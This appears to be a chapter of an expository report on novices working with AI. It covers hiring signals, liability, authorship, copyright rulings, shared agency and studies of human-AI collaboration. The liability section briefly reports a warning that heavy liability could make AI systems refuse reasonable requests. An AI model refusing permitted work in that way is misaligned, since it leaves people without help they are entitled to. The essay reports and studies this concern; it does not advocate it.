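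A contributor who saves an hour by not checking the code may take up more than an hour of a maintainer's time. Some projects have stopped inviting such work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites a news report that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was ending its payments for bug reports after receiving many poor AI-written ones. But according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% of the project AI policies that researchers examined allow AI-assisted contributions, 74% require human involvement, and 51% require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

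The same thing can happen within a company. IG Group's technology specialists probably wrote articles much faster with AI, but any extra time an editor spent fixing them would reduce the total time saved.

### When good writing stops showing skill

Employers and investors can't directly see whether someone knows a field, so they judge this partly by how well the person writes about it. This works because a convincing application is harder to write without the knowledge. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a paper in *Management Science*, tested what happens when applicants can use ChatGPT.

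In 2023, the researchers asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches, both in a field they had worked in and in one they hadn't. A data scientist, for example, also applied for a job in management consulting. Participants first wrote each text without ChatGPT and could then use ChatGPT to improve it. Another 801 people with relevant experience of hiring or investing estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. They knew which texts the writer could have improved with ChatGPT.

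ChatGPT made the texts better on average but more alike, and errors in judging the writers' experience rose by 4% to 9%. Evaluators gave writers an average 45% chance of being experts with or without ChatGPT, but ChatGPT made it harder to tell which ones were. It also raised the amount evaluators were willing to pay for other evidence, such as a background check, by 6% to 9%, or about $2.

These effects are small, and one measure of error showed no clear increase. The evaluators' accuracy also had little room to fall. Across all the texts, they rated 36% of the experts' texts and 32% of the non-experts' texts as more than 60% likely to come from an expert.

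AI can also make differences in skill easier to see. Suppose experts' applications score 8 out of 12 and novices' score 5. If AI adds one point for experts and three for novices, the scores become 9 and 8, and evaluators will struggle to tell them apart. If it adds three points for experts and one for novices, the scores become 11 and 6. Among writers from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT improved the experts' texts more than the novices', much as in the second case, and there was some evidence that evaluators judged these writers more accurately as a result. The researchers suggest that knowing a field's English vocabulary helped the experts use ChatGPT.

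When AI does make applications more alike, some of the harm falls on skilled people. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models senders who show their ability through the quality of their work. If AI makes good work easy enough to imitate, strong and weak senders may submit work of the same quality, because standing out would take a strong sender more effort than the recognition is worth.

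### Warranties, liability and certification

A warranty makes the seller pay if the work fails. It can also help buyers identify good sellers, because it costs bad ones more. If a seller promises $1,000 for each failure, the promise costs an average of $20 per job when 2% of jobs fail and $200 when 20% fail. But buyers of credence goods often don't notice failures. If they notice only one in ten, those costs fall to $2 and $20, and a bad seller can easily afford to match a good seller's warranty.

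Warranties therefore suit work whose failure eventually becomes obvious, or work that buyer and seller can agree in advance how to test. The tenant could refund the $20 if a court finds that the rule in a letter doesn't exist, though most disputes never reach a court. Based on a model rather than observation, Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will compete by insuring the results of their systems' work.

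Liability makes someone legally responsible for harm even if they promised nothing. In Zhang and colleagues' model, it works even when users understand nothing about reliability. In the earlier example, suppose the less reliable system costs its maker an average of $2.50 more per user in compensation than the reliable one. The extra cost of offering the reliable system then falls from $3 to 50 cents, so the share of users who must understand the certificate falls from 50% to 25%. If 30% understand it, a company could now profit from the reliable system, provided it was cheap enough to develop and certify.

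In Erlei's experiments, liability did get more buyers to take part, but the design prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved. In real markets, someone has to notice the harm, prove it and show who caused it. Erlei and Meub note that it is often impossible to prove that an expert was dishonest or negligent. With AI, the developer may also blame the user for a bad prompt. Zhang and colleagues warn that too much liability could keep new companies out and make AI systems refuse reasonable requests. They suggest reducing liability for companies that pass an audit.

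Certification can apply to an AI system or to a single piece of work. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested labels for systems. Participants could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Showing each system's accuracy helped people avoid the bad ones, but showing the quality of its data did not. The benefit of showing accuracy was large enough to offset twice as many bad systems, though it was smaller when most of the systems were bad. With full information, people avoided the bad systems but handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though the good systems were right 90% of the time. The labels were always truthful and much simpler than a real audit report.

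A label for a system can't show whether a particular letter is right, so a specialist might have to check each one. The specialist in the earlier worked example catches 80% of flawed outputs. If 20% of letters are flawed and a flaw costs the neighbour a $1,000 deposit, the neighbour loses an average of $200 with an unchecked letter and $40 with a checked one. The check therefore saves up to $160, before the cost of replacing letters the specialist rejects. For a $100 deposit, it saves at most $16, which is unlikely to buy much of a lawyer's time.

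The neighbour also can't tell whether the lawyer read the letter carefully, so the certificate is itself a credence good. Making the lawyer liable for mistakes would help, but the lawyer would probably charge more for the risk.

Sharing one check among many users would cost each of them less. A lawyer could charge $500 to check a standard letter, and the tenant could reuse it for 50 neighbours at $10 each, changing only the names, dates and sums. This works as long as their cases are alike in the ways that matter legally. Someone still has to notice when a case differs, and the tenant may not know what to look for.

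## Whose work is it?

Suppose the tenant wrote the prompts for the tenant's standard letter, an AI wrote most of the text, a lawyer corrected the legal paragraph, and a neighbour signed it. All three people could call it "my letter", each in a different sense.

The neighbour might mean that the letter feels like their own (psychological ownership) or only that their name is on it (declared authorship). The tenant might mean that the law makes them its author, so nobody else may copy it. The lawyer might mean that they have to answer for it, by explaining the legal paragraph if someone challenges it and correcting it if it is wrong.

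| | Feels it is theirs | Signs it | Has copyright in it | Has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | Perhaps a little | Yes | No | To the landlord |
| Tenant | Probably | No | At most in wording they wrote | To the neighbour who paid $20 |
| Lawyer | Probably not | No | At most in wording they wrote | For the legal paragraph |

People who write their own letters usually get all four together, so they rarely need to tell them apart. AI separates them, so novices can easily sign work they can't answer for.

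### Feeling that the work is yours

Polimetla and Gero (2025), in *A Paradigm for Creative Ownership*, use a standard definition of psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing, or a piece of it, is "theirs". They suggest that with creative work this feeling depends on nine things, including how much control and effort the person put in, whether they conceived the work, and whether they made it with their own hands. Some of these can be present without others. Someone who fills in a paint-by-numbers kit, for example, paints the whole picture but decides almost nothing about it, and a patron who commissions a painting may have thought about it for months without touching a brush. Polimetla and Gero had not yet tested their framework on working artists.

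People seem to differ in what makes a text feel like their own. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, had nine professional creative writers and nine non-professionals write for 15 minutes with an AI that continued their stories, then interviewed them. The non-professionals tended to feel that the text was theirs if the ideas were. The professionals cared more about style and wording, and one suggested judging ownership by how much of the AI's text the writer had kept unchanged. A few people from both groups judged by effort, including a poet who said, "I have to say that I did this, that I sweated it out."

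The study's title comes from a novelist who compared writing with AI to using pancake mix in the 1950s. As he told the story, the mix needed only water, but cooks felt they were cheating until the makers told them to add an egg.

The study had 18 participants and used GPT-3.5, an old model, so it can only suggest how writers think. But the difference between the groups makes sense if people base their claim to a text on the part of the work they know how to judge. A novelist sees dozens of choices in a paragraph that a non-writer would not notice, and so is more aware of how many the AI has made. If that is right, which Carrera and colleagues did not test, novices may feel more ownership of AI output because they can't see how much of it they left to the AI.

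A writer's confidence may also matter. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) gave 302 people half an hour to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1 and offered a bonus for the best essays. After each exchange with the AI, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could do the task alone and how much they trusted the AI to help. On average, confidence fell by about 0.12 points per exchange and trust rose by about 0.11. The table shows the three most common patterns in participants' confidence.

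| Confidence while writing | People | Average rating before starting | Average rating overall | Feeling of being the essay's author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed about the same | 171 | 6.0 | 6.0 | Strongest |
| Fell, then recovered | 33 | 6.1 | 5.0 | In between |
| Fell by two points or more | 83 | 6.0 | 3.7 | Weakest |

The essays of people who lost confidence were also closer to the AI's text, in wording and ideas, than those of people whose confidence held steady. People who lost confidence asked the AI to edit their work more often. Those who regained it asked for feedback more often than those who did not. By contrast, people whose trust in the AI rose took about as much from it, and felt about as much like authors, as people whose trust stayed the same.

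The study does not show that losing confidence makes people copy. Pasting in polished paragraphs might make people doubt that they could have written them, or finding the essay hard might cause both the copying and the loss of confidence. The task was also probably within most participants' abilities, since they were native English speakers whose confidence averaged about 6 out of 7 at the start. A designer who never expected to be able to do a statistical analysis has much less confidence to lose.

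### Putting your name to it

In 2024, Fiona Draxler and colleagues found that people did not feel they owned AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. They called this the "AI ghostwriter effect". According to Carrera and colleagues' summary of the research, participants felt more ownership when they had more influence on the text, and they were more willing to claim authorship when an AI had helped them than when a person had. One possible reason is that a human ghostwriter might object.

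The programming students who used ChatGPT, however, felt less ownership of their code than those who used Google, and very few said they were its only author.

When someone signs a document at work, clients also know whom to complain to. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026), in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, interviewed 27 people from 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the interviews took place from July to October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The interviewees rarely found it hard to get a draft, and spent their effort on turning it into something they could defend to a client.

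Some users reworked AI text to make it their own. A trainer in the Nigerian power sector described adding "serious inputs" to AI-written training manuals to "claim it", citing copyright and plagiarism. The founder of a business development firm replaced the AI's wording with their own until others would find it difficult or impossible to tell where the text came from. A sales manager with dyslexia answered most emails with ChatGPT's help and edited the replies to "sound like me".

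These people rewrote AI output for different reasons. The sales manager wanted the emails to be in their own voice, the founder wanted to hide the AI's part, and the trainer wanted the right to call the manuals their own. It is less clear that rewriting can achieve the trainer's goal than the other two.

### Does rewriting make it yours?

Novices' revisions often don't improve AI output. At IG Group, the technology specialists' articles were no better with AI than without it, and their edits often made the AI's text worse. The hypothetical novice reviewer could make more needless changes than corrections. It may seem odd that unhelpful revisions could give anyone a claim to the work.

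A user who rewrites a paragraph of AI output is the author of the new paragraph, even if the old one was better. A user who deletes "without prejudice" from a settlement offer has likewise made their own decision, and is responsible for it if the other side uses the offer in court.

But users can claim only the changes they made. Suppose an AI drafts a manual of 1,000 words, a trainer rewrites 300 of them, and a panel of engineers rates the two versions as equally good. The trainer can claim the 300 words but not the manual's quality, because the AI's draft was already as good. Nor does the rewriting show that the trainer knows whether the other 700 words are right. If the panel had preferred the AI's draft, the trainer would be responsible for the difference.

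What the 300 words do also matters. If the trainer only swapped in synonyms to hide the AI's style, a simple computer program could have done the same. Like the egg in the pancake mix, those changes might make the manual feel more like the trainer's own without adding much. If the trainer replaced the examples because these trainees work with different equipment, the 300 words could be a large contribution, because they come from the trainer's own view of what the manual needs.

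### Controlling the standards

In *What Makes Creation Human?*, Cao (2026) builds a theory of authorship on this idea. Cao argues that authorship depends on whether the person's own reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how many steps the person carries out, who had the first idea or who makes the final selection.

A person can pass this test while doing very little by hand. Someone who can't paint may have observed family life closely and know what they want a picture to express. They can have an AI paint it, reject the versions that don't express it, and redirect the AI until one does. Someone who writes dozens of prompts and picks a favourite fails the test if they only react to what the system offers them. Cao concludes that an author can leave the execution to AI but must control the standards for keeping or rejecting outputs, which means deciding what would make the work good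 and how its parts should fit together.

These standards can change along the way. An AI's unexpected suggestion might show the person that they wanted something else, and they can still be the author if they can question the new direction and their reasons affect what happens next. This last condition is meant to exclude reasons invented afterwards, such as when someone gets a lucky result and claims they intended it all along. Cao asks whether the work would have turned out differently if the person's reasons had been different. The person doesn't need to be able to put their reasons into words. A feeling that "something is wrong here" can be enough if it consistently leads them to reject and revise.

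Cao writes mainly about creative work and presents this kind of control as necessary but not sufficient for authorship. The theory is also not a test of legal authorship. But it can be applied to a novice who has standards for some parts of the work and none for others, such as the tenant writing their first letter.

By Cao's test, the tenant is the author of the letter's aim and tone but not of its legal argument. They know how firm they want to be, and because they hope to go on living there, they would reject a draft that threatened a lawsuit. But they had no reasons of their own about the law that could have shaped the legal paragraph, and they would have kept it just as readily if the AI had cited another plausible rule or made one up.

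If a lawyer had drafted the legal paragraph, the lawyer would be its author, but here it has no human author. This is consistent with Cao's theory, which allows several people to share a work and requires only that each person's credit match the decisions they shaped. But it means a letter signed by one person can have parts that no person wrote or judged.

Borrowed standards are harder to classify. Suppose the tenant asks the AI what a good demand letter contains, and it replies that the letter should state a deadline and a legal basis. The tenant checks the draft against this advice, finds no deadline, and asks the AI to revise it. They seem to be controlling the standards. Cao accepts that everyone's standards come partly from other people, and asks whether the person can question and reject them. The tenant is applying a standard without yet controlling it, because they don't know when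 a deadline would be a mistake, as a law student who learned the same advice from a textbook might.

People can also have firm standards that are wrong for the task. The technology specialists at IG who cut the marketing language from their articles had clear reasons, which came from writing technical documentation, and those reasons changed the text. They pass Cao's test more easily than the data scientist who "added random stuff" to sound like marketing. Their articles still suited the website less well. Even this demanding account of authorship requires only that the author exercise judgement, whether or not that judgement is good.

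### Is the idea enough?

A more generous view is that whoever conceives a work is its author. Jovanovska, Ghosh and colleagues interviewed three artists with academic backgrounds and two content creators for *Man, Machine, and Masterpiece* (2026), and four of the five held some version of this view. One pointed out that people credit Michelangelo with the Sistine Chapel ceiling even though apprentices helped him. Another had made an artwork in which viewers could destroy a violin, and did not regard the viewers as owners of the work because they had contributed nothing to the concept. The fifth criticized the view, comparing it to that of a factory owner who claims his workers' product because the concept was his.

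To provoke discussion, the researchers showed everyone videos of an imaginary system called ArtSplit, which divides the ownership of an image between the artist and the AI. An artist who wrote a prompt and uploaded reference pictures got 55%, and so did one who also refined the image, which the content creators thought was unfair. One academic artist asked what could justify giving a prompt 20% of the credit instead of 30%.

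The researchers also asked what people would do if the AI produced the image they wanted almost immediately. All five said they would not keep working just to raise their percentage. One said that what mattered was "getting the artwork I wanted". On this view, an artist can own a work that took almost no effort, as long as it matches what they had in mind.

This view is attractive for novices, because the idea is often their main contribution. It suits conceptual art best, where the idea may be most of what the audience values. In much of the work people hand to AI, though, the idea is very common or someone else's. Thousands of tenants want their deposits back, but wanting that does not make any of them the author of a letter. In the think-aloud study by Ma and colleagues, the question of which employees would leave came from a company's hiring test. If only the idea counted, all 20 notebooks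 would be the company's work. But the idea did not include the decisions that made an analysis good or bad, such as how to build a stand-in for the missing label.

Comparing novices who use AI to Michelangelo directing his apprentices also supports the novices' claim to authorship less than it seems to. Michelangelo could have done the apprentices' painting himself, and he could see their mistakes. A patron who commissions a ceiling has an idea for it too, but we don't call the patron its painter.

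The artist who mentioned Michelangelo also distinguished a concept from an instruction. Asking an AI for a picture of a frog to illustrate an article is an instruction, and there may be no deeper idea behind it. The artist doubted that people want to be the author of something that only has to serve a purpose. Most tenants probably wouldn't care about being the author of the letter either, as long as they got their deposit back.

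### What copyright requires

Copyright protects how someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or facts. Nobody can own the legal rule in the tenant's letter, though someone may own the wording.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) states that a person has copyright only in expression that a human determined, and that prompts alone don't give users enough control over what current systems produce. A prompt says what the user wants, but the system decides how to express it, and the same prompt can produce different results each time. People keep the copyright in their own writing if it is still recognisable in the output, and they can also gain protection for creative changes to AI-generated material or for a creative arrangement of it.

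In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the courts rejected the idea that an AI system could be the author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). This leaves the lower court's ruling in place but does not settle how much a human has to contribute.

In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, Jason Allen sued after the Copyright Office refused to register a picture he made with the image generator Midjourney, which had won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* describes the arguments. Allen says he refined the picture with more than 600 prompts and that using AI is no different from using a camera, which courts have long accepted as a tool for making original works. The Office replies that copyright covers only the expressive elements a human created. In the U.S. Copyright Office's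 *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, the government asked the court to decide in its favour without a trial. The case was still pending on 28 May, the date of Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

The number of prompts does not show how much control Allen had. One artist in the ArtSplit interviews compared generating images to rolling a die, where the number you want may come up on the first roll or the fiftieth. If Allen's 600 attempts were like that, they took patience more than control. But if he used each result to steer the picture towards something he had in mind, he might well be its author by Cao's test, even if the court decides that he has no copyright.

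The European Union has a similar requirement. Jovanovska and colleagues explain that EU law protects a work if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning the author made free and creative choices visible in its final form. Effort alone does not count, and anything made entirely by AI has no protection. Even someone who writes prompts or edits the result may not qualify if the system determined most of what makes the work expressive. EU law doesn't define authorship, so courts work out the details case by case.

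In both legal systems, authorship depends on control over the expression, not on the author's skill. As the letter shows, that control is separate from the competence to judge the expression.

| | Knows housing law | Does not know housing law |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the AI's letter almost unchanged | Can vouch for the law, but has little or no copyright | Cannot vouch for the law, and has little or no copyright |
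| Rewrites the letter in their own words | Can vouch for the law, and probably has copyright in the wording | Cannot vouch for the law, but probably has copyright in the wording |

A novice who rewrites a sound draft badly may therefore have a stronger copyright claim to it than a specialist who checks it carefully and changes nothing. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect people's creative expression, but it means that owning the copyright is not evidence of understanding the work.

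Copyright hardly matters for a letter that one person sends once, but it could matter to the tenant's business. If an AI wrote most of the standard letter, a competitor might be free to copy it, including a legal paragraph that the tenant paid a lawyer $500 to check. The competitor could then charge less than the $10 that the tenant needs from each of 50 neighbours to recover the lawyer's fee. If this happened often, people would have less reason to pay for a check that benefits everyone who uses the letter.

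### Answering for work nobody can trace

If the landlord thinks the letter cites a rule that doesn't exist, they will write back to the neighbour who signed it. The neighbour will ask the tenant, who may no longer remember whether the rule came from the AI, the lawyer or something they read online.

In *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for an academic workshop, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) call this problem "contribution dissolution". They argue that it starts before anyone shares the work, because people develop ideas in conversation with an AI and often can't say later which ones were their own. They cite a study in which people were worst at remembering the source of content when they had done some steps themselves and left others to AI. Teamwork adds to the confusion. An AI asked to clean up meeting notes may restructure the argument and change who seems to have made the main point.

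The organisers planned an exercise to show the limits of keeping better records. Groups would receive a finished report, its earlier drafts and a full log of how the team used AI, and try to work out who had the central idea, whose view won when two people disagreed, what the AI's rewriting lost, and who should be accountable if the main claim was wrong. The organisers predicted that the log would not settle any of these questions, because it can't show whether a person understood a claim or could have defended it. The proposal reports no results. A log would still help with simpler questions, such as whether the AI or the lawyer had supplied the rule.

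In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a position paper for the same workshop, Ye (2026) suggests worrying less about where a judgement came from and more about who will take responsibility for it. Ye uses the term "unowned judgment" for a judgement shaped by AI that no person or institution is prepared to answer for. For example, a peer reviewer might use an objection that an AI suggested. Ye thinks this can be acceptable if the reviewer has assessed the objection independently, agrees with it and can defend it. A reviewer who submits an objection they don't understand has not taken responsibility for it, even if they disclose that they used AI.

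Ye proposes that institutions identify the most important judgements in a piece of work and require someone to own each of them. That person would have to explain the reasoning, endorse the conclusion, respond to challenges and correct any mistakes. They would not need to keep a record of every prompt.

A novice can't pass such a checkpoint for the parts they can't judge. The tenant could answer for the letter's dates and tone but would have to remove the legal paragraph or find someone else to answer for it. A Kenyan law firm in the study by Abdulhamid and colleagues relied on its librarian, who checked official publications to see whether Parliament had changed the law. A partner also told staff to treat AI output as a starting point and go back to the legislation itself.

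A partner in a Nigerian supplies firm said that AI helped them contribute far more to a joint proposal than many people who knew the area, though they had little experience or understanding of it themselves. The partner may be right, but the researchers had only this account and no assessment of the proposal. A trainer who rewrote manuals to "claim" them recommended using AI only within one's own field, because outside it "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

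People also have reasons to hide the AI's part. Cao cites an argument that users of AI take the full blame when something goes wrong but have to share the credit when it goes well. But an experiment that Cao also cites found that people who had more help received less credit and were also held less responsible, whether the help came from an AI or a person. Ye describes a study of Chinese newsrooms in which journalists avoided telling colleagues about their AI use because it might make them look lazy or careless. Novices who hide their AI use also hide the competence gap. A colleague who thinks a designer worked out the statistics has less reason to check them than one who knows they came from an AI.

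### Explaining a paper on video

An academic conference could set up a checkpoint roughly like the one Ye proposes. It could let authors use AI but require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

Such a rule would make it less important to know who wrote each part. An author who got the central proof from an AI could submit it, as long as somebody on the paper had learned it well enough to explain it. But an author could read out an explanation that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why a step is true. Live questions would be a better test but would take much more time. For a conference with 1,600 submissions, 15 minutes of questions for each would take 400 hours.

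Being able to explain a proof is also different from the proof being correct. A mathematician might explain an argument clearly and still overlook a gap in it, while a proof checker can confirm a proof that nobody has understood. Researchers want to understand why a theorem is true, so it makes sense for a conference to ask for an explanation even when a computer has checked the proof. But the tenant's neighbours mostly need the letter to state the rule correctly.

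A few questions can still reveal that nobody can vouch for a piece of work. In the think-aloud study, hardly any novices could explain which variables their model used, so a colleague who asked would have known not to rely on their notebooks. This check would have worked less well on the experts, who could explain more but were almost as prone to label leakage.

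## Can a novice and a more capable system share the work?

People often call AI systems collaborators or teammates, but a novice may spend hours exchanging drafts and corrections with an AI and still be unable to explain the result. The novice may have shared the work with the AI, or may only have handed it over and accepted what came back. Which of these happened depends partly on what it takes for two people to share work.

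### Moving a piano

Suppose two friends are carrying a piano upstairs. When the one in front slows at the landing, the one behind slows too. If the one behind traps a hand, the other stops and takes more of the weight. Each wants the two of them to get the piano upstairs.

In 1992 the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an account of "shared cooperative activity". Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Friends walking together show all three. Strangers on a crowded pavement aren't walking together, even though they respond to each other by adjusting their steps to avoid colliding.

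That example comes from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, and Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, uses it to show why an account of acting together needs more than responsiveness. He proposes five conditions, which for the piano would be roughly these:

- Each friend intends that they move the piano together.
- Each intends to do this partly through the other's intention, which rules out tricking or forcing the other into it.
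- Each intends that their plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Other things being equal, each will keep going if the other does, and only if the other does.
- Both can know all of this about each other.

The friends' plans must fit together but needn't be identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who each intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. They don't yet share an intention to paint it. But they could agree on a colour for different reasons, just as one friend may want the piano upstairs to play it and the other to clear the hallway.

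Bratman offers his conditions as sufficient, not necessary. People who meet them will normally be acting together, but there may be other ways to do so.

The friends also need common ground, which means knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and know they share. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people add to it during a conversation. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood it, until both believe they understand each other well enough for their current purpose. If one friend says "left a bit", the other may ask "my left?", and once the first says "yes", they both know which way to go. The evidence needed depends on the purpose. A nod may be enough during gossip, but someone taking down a reference number may read it back.

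### The argument from the competence gap

Partners in shared work have reasons for accepting or rejecting each other's contributions. If two friends are moving a piano and one suggests tilting it, the other can object that it will hit the lamp. A novice who can't assess a system's contribution can still accept or refuse it, but not based on how well the system is doing the job. On this argument, the novice has delegated the work rather than shared it.

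This argument relies on Bratman's idea of mutual responsiveness, though he does not make it himself. The philosopher Thomas Grundmann's preemptionism about human experts is similar. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes him as saying that a layperson's own reasoning "is to be bracketed". People who follow this advice have nothing of their own to add. Mitchell and colleagues' description of AI users as approvers suggests the same.

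Besides accepting or refusing the output, a novice can ask the system a question, and the answer may give them something they can judge. Suppose a charity's treasurer can't assess an AI's forecast but asks what it assumes about donations. If the AI replies that it assumes 4% growth, the treasurer may have reason to doubt that figure, knowing that the largest donor has just moved away.

Questions don't always help. The treasurer might understand that the forecast uses a particular statistical method but not know whether the method is suitable. Common ground requires people to understand what each other means, which is easier than knowing whether it is true. The argument works for only some contributions, so it can't show that a novice never shares any part of a job.

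### Clients, architects and scientists

People already work together across wide competence gaps. A client tells an architect that the kitchen is too dark. The architect suggests a wider window but explains that it would need a steel beam costing another $6,000. The client decides that paler walls and a window smaller than the architect's would do. The client couldn't have sized the beam, but the two designed the kitchen together, each changing their plans in response to what the other knew.

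The philosopher Hardwig (1985) pointed out in *Epistemic Dependence* that scientists, like laypeople, often rely on scientific work they lack the time or competence to check. He argued that relying on experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself, because someone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with cruder and less informed beliefs. *Trust in Science*, a chapter in a philosophy handbook, calls this reliance epistemic dependence. It arises, for example, when someone else has the evidence you want and relying on them makes more sense than collecting and mastering it yourself.

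Partners can share work without each being able to assess every contribution, as they do in nearly all large scientific projects. Bratman's conditions require the partners' plans to fit together, but they don't require this ability. A biologist's plan can fit with a statistician's even if neither could do the other's job.

But people who rely on other people have support that AI users lack. The client can check whether the architect has a licence, talk to previous clients, and sue if the roof falls in. Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts can make this reliance less blind. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, a position paper that grew out of a workshop with 70 participants, that good teams also develop a shared sense of who knows what. A programmer, for example, learns which colleagues to trust on questions about the database.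 AI systems lack the reputations, expected roles and accountability that help people interpret a human colleague's mistakes.

People with unequal competence can still share work when they have some basis for relying on each other. Whether novices have enough basis for relying on an AI depends on the task and on how well they know the system.

### Solving problems the AI cannot solve alone

Novices may also know things the AI doesn't, such as what the work is for and what would suit their situation. If they contribute something useful, a novice and an AI together should sometimes succeed where the AI alone fails.

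*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) looked for this in existing data from 667 people. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions on maths, physics or moral reasoning alone, then nine more with a chatbot, and earned ten cents for each right answer. The original researchers had randomly assigned each person either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Riedl and Weidmann estimated how much each chatbot helped after accounting for question difficulty and each person's ability.

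| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, right answers | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| AI alone, right answers | 71% | 39% |
| Estimated gain for people from using the AI | 24 points | 16 points |
| Wrong answers alone that became right with the AI, as a share of tasks | 29% | 25% |
| Right answers alone that became wrong with the AI, as a share of tasks | 8.6% | 12.3% |

People did better with Llama's help, even though Llama alone did worse than they did. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself. On those questions, the estimated odds of a right answer slightly more than doubled, so someone with a 30% chance alone would have about a 49% chance with the AI.

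This could still be a matter of choosing well between two answers. Riedl and Weidmann count such choices as part of what they call synergy, but they also looked at cases where the person and the AI would each probably have been wrong alone. In those cases, the pairs did 4.6 percentage points better than if they had always followed whichever of the two was more accurate on that question. The plausible range is 0.9 to 8.1 points, so the gain could be small.

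For comparison, the researchers applied the same method to an experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. They gained when the AI was right, but did worse than people working alone on every question it got wrong. Being able to talk to the AI may explain the difference, but the two datasets also differed in their tasks and AI systems.

People who answered the questions well on their own were only somewhat more likely to answer them well with AI (a correlation of 0.34). Those whose prompts showed more attention to what the AI knew or needed to know did better with it, but not clearly better without it. A novice could therefore still be good at working with AI. However, an AI model rated the prompts, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they can't show this attention caused the better results.

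The study is weaker evidence about real novices than it may seem. Participants got more than half of the questions right alone, so they could already do much of the task. They could see the possible answers, and recognising a right answer is usually easier than producing one. Maths problems also give people something to reason about, unlike the film trivia in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, where people did much worse with a chatbot. Both models Riedl and Weidmann used are old by now, and a newer model would leave far fewer questions of this kind for people to correct.

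A better joint result also doesn't show that two parties shared the work. A shopper who is bad at multiplication can use a calculator to work out a bill that neither could work out alone, since the calculator has no record of what is in the basket. But nobody would say that they went shopping together. Two parties can also share the work and get a bad result, as when two friends paint a house together and do it badly.

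### Who leads

Bratman's description is closer to how people and AI systems interact than to their score. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations held on the Claude website in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic had an AI model sort the conversations into categories the researchers designed, and the researchers saw only the totals.

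The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of the conversations, and the AI worked with little or no human input in 18%. At most about 10% were equal partnerships, so sharing the work would be rare if it meant equal control.

Bratman's conditions don't require equal control, so one friend can direct the piano move while the other follows. By that standard, the figures on what people did with the output are more encouraging. People most often reworked it substantially for their own situation, doing so in 46% of conversations about trivial matters, 60% of those with serious consequences, and 52% of those with the highest stakes. They used it unchanged in 21% of the trivial conversations and 13% of the highest-stakes ones.

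When the stakes were highest, people reworked and criticised the output less than they did one level below, and more often just tried to understand it. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken oversight where it matters most. A competence gap may explain the pattern, since legal and financial questions had the highest stakes and people may have known too little to criticise the answers. Or they may have wanted an explanation and never meant to produce a document.

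The 72% figure doesn't show how many people could judge what they received. Someone who gives an AI twenty instructions about a spreadsheet is leading the conversation, even if they can't read any of its formulas. The researchers had no measure of users' expertise or of whether the output was right. They had also refined the instructions for each category until the AI's labels matched their own on a sample of only ten conversations. They left out Anthropic's agent products, where people probably direct fewer of the steps.

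The balance also varied a lot by task. The AI worked with little or no human input in 59% of conversations about making presentations and 43% of those about making spreadsheets, but in only 5% of those about personal medical guidance. Users can describe the spreadsheet they want once, but they have to keep supplying information about their own symptoms.

### Who repairs misunderstandings

Almost half of the conversations had a problem, such as a vague request, a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. In 42% of these, the user and the AI both contributed, typically because the user left something out and the AI guessed wrong. Users tried to fix the problem in 79% of all the conversations that had one.

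Exchanges led to clarification, improvement or learning 82% of the time when users challenged the AI's reasoning, and 77% of the time when they corrected a factual error. Both take some knowledge of the subject, which makes them hard for novices. But asking for a simpler answer, which anyone can do, worked about as well, at 80%. An AI judged these outcomes from the conversations, so an exchange it rated "productive" may still have ended with a wrong answer that pleased the user.

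Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, argue that who fixes mistakes and misunderstandings is a good guide to how far people and AI systems are collaborating. They interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology organisations, and distinguished three arrangements. In one-shot assistance, the user asks, the AI answers, and the user fixes whatever is wrong. In weak collaboration, the two go back and forth, but the user still has to work out what the AI misunderstood and correct it. In grounded collaboration, the AI helps find misunderstandings, for example by stating its assumptions or asking what an unclear request means.

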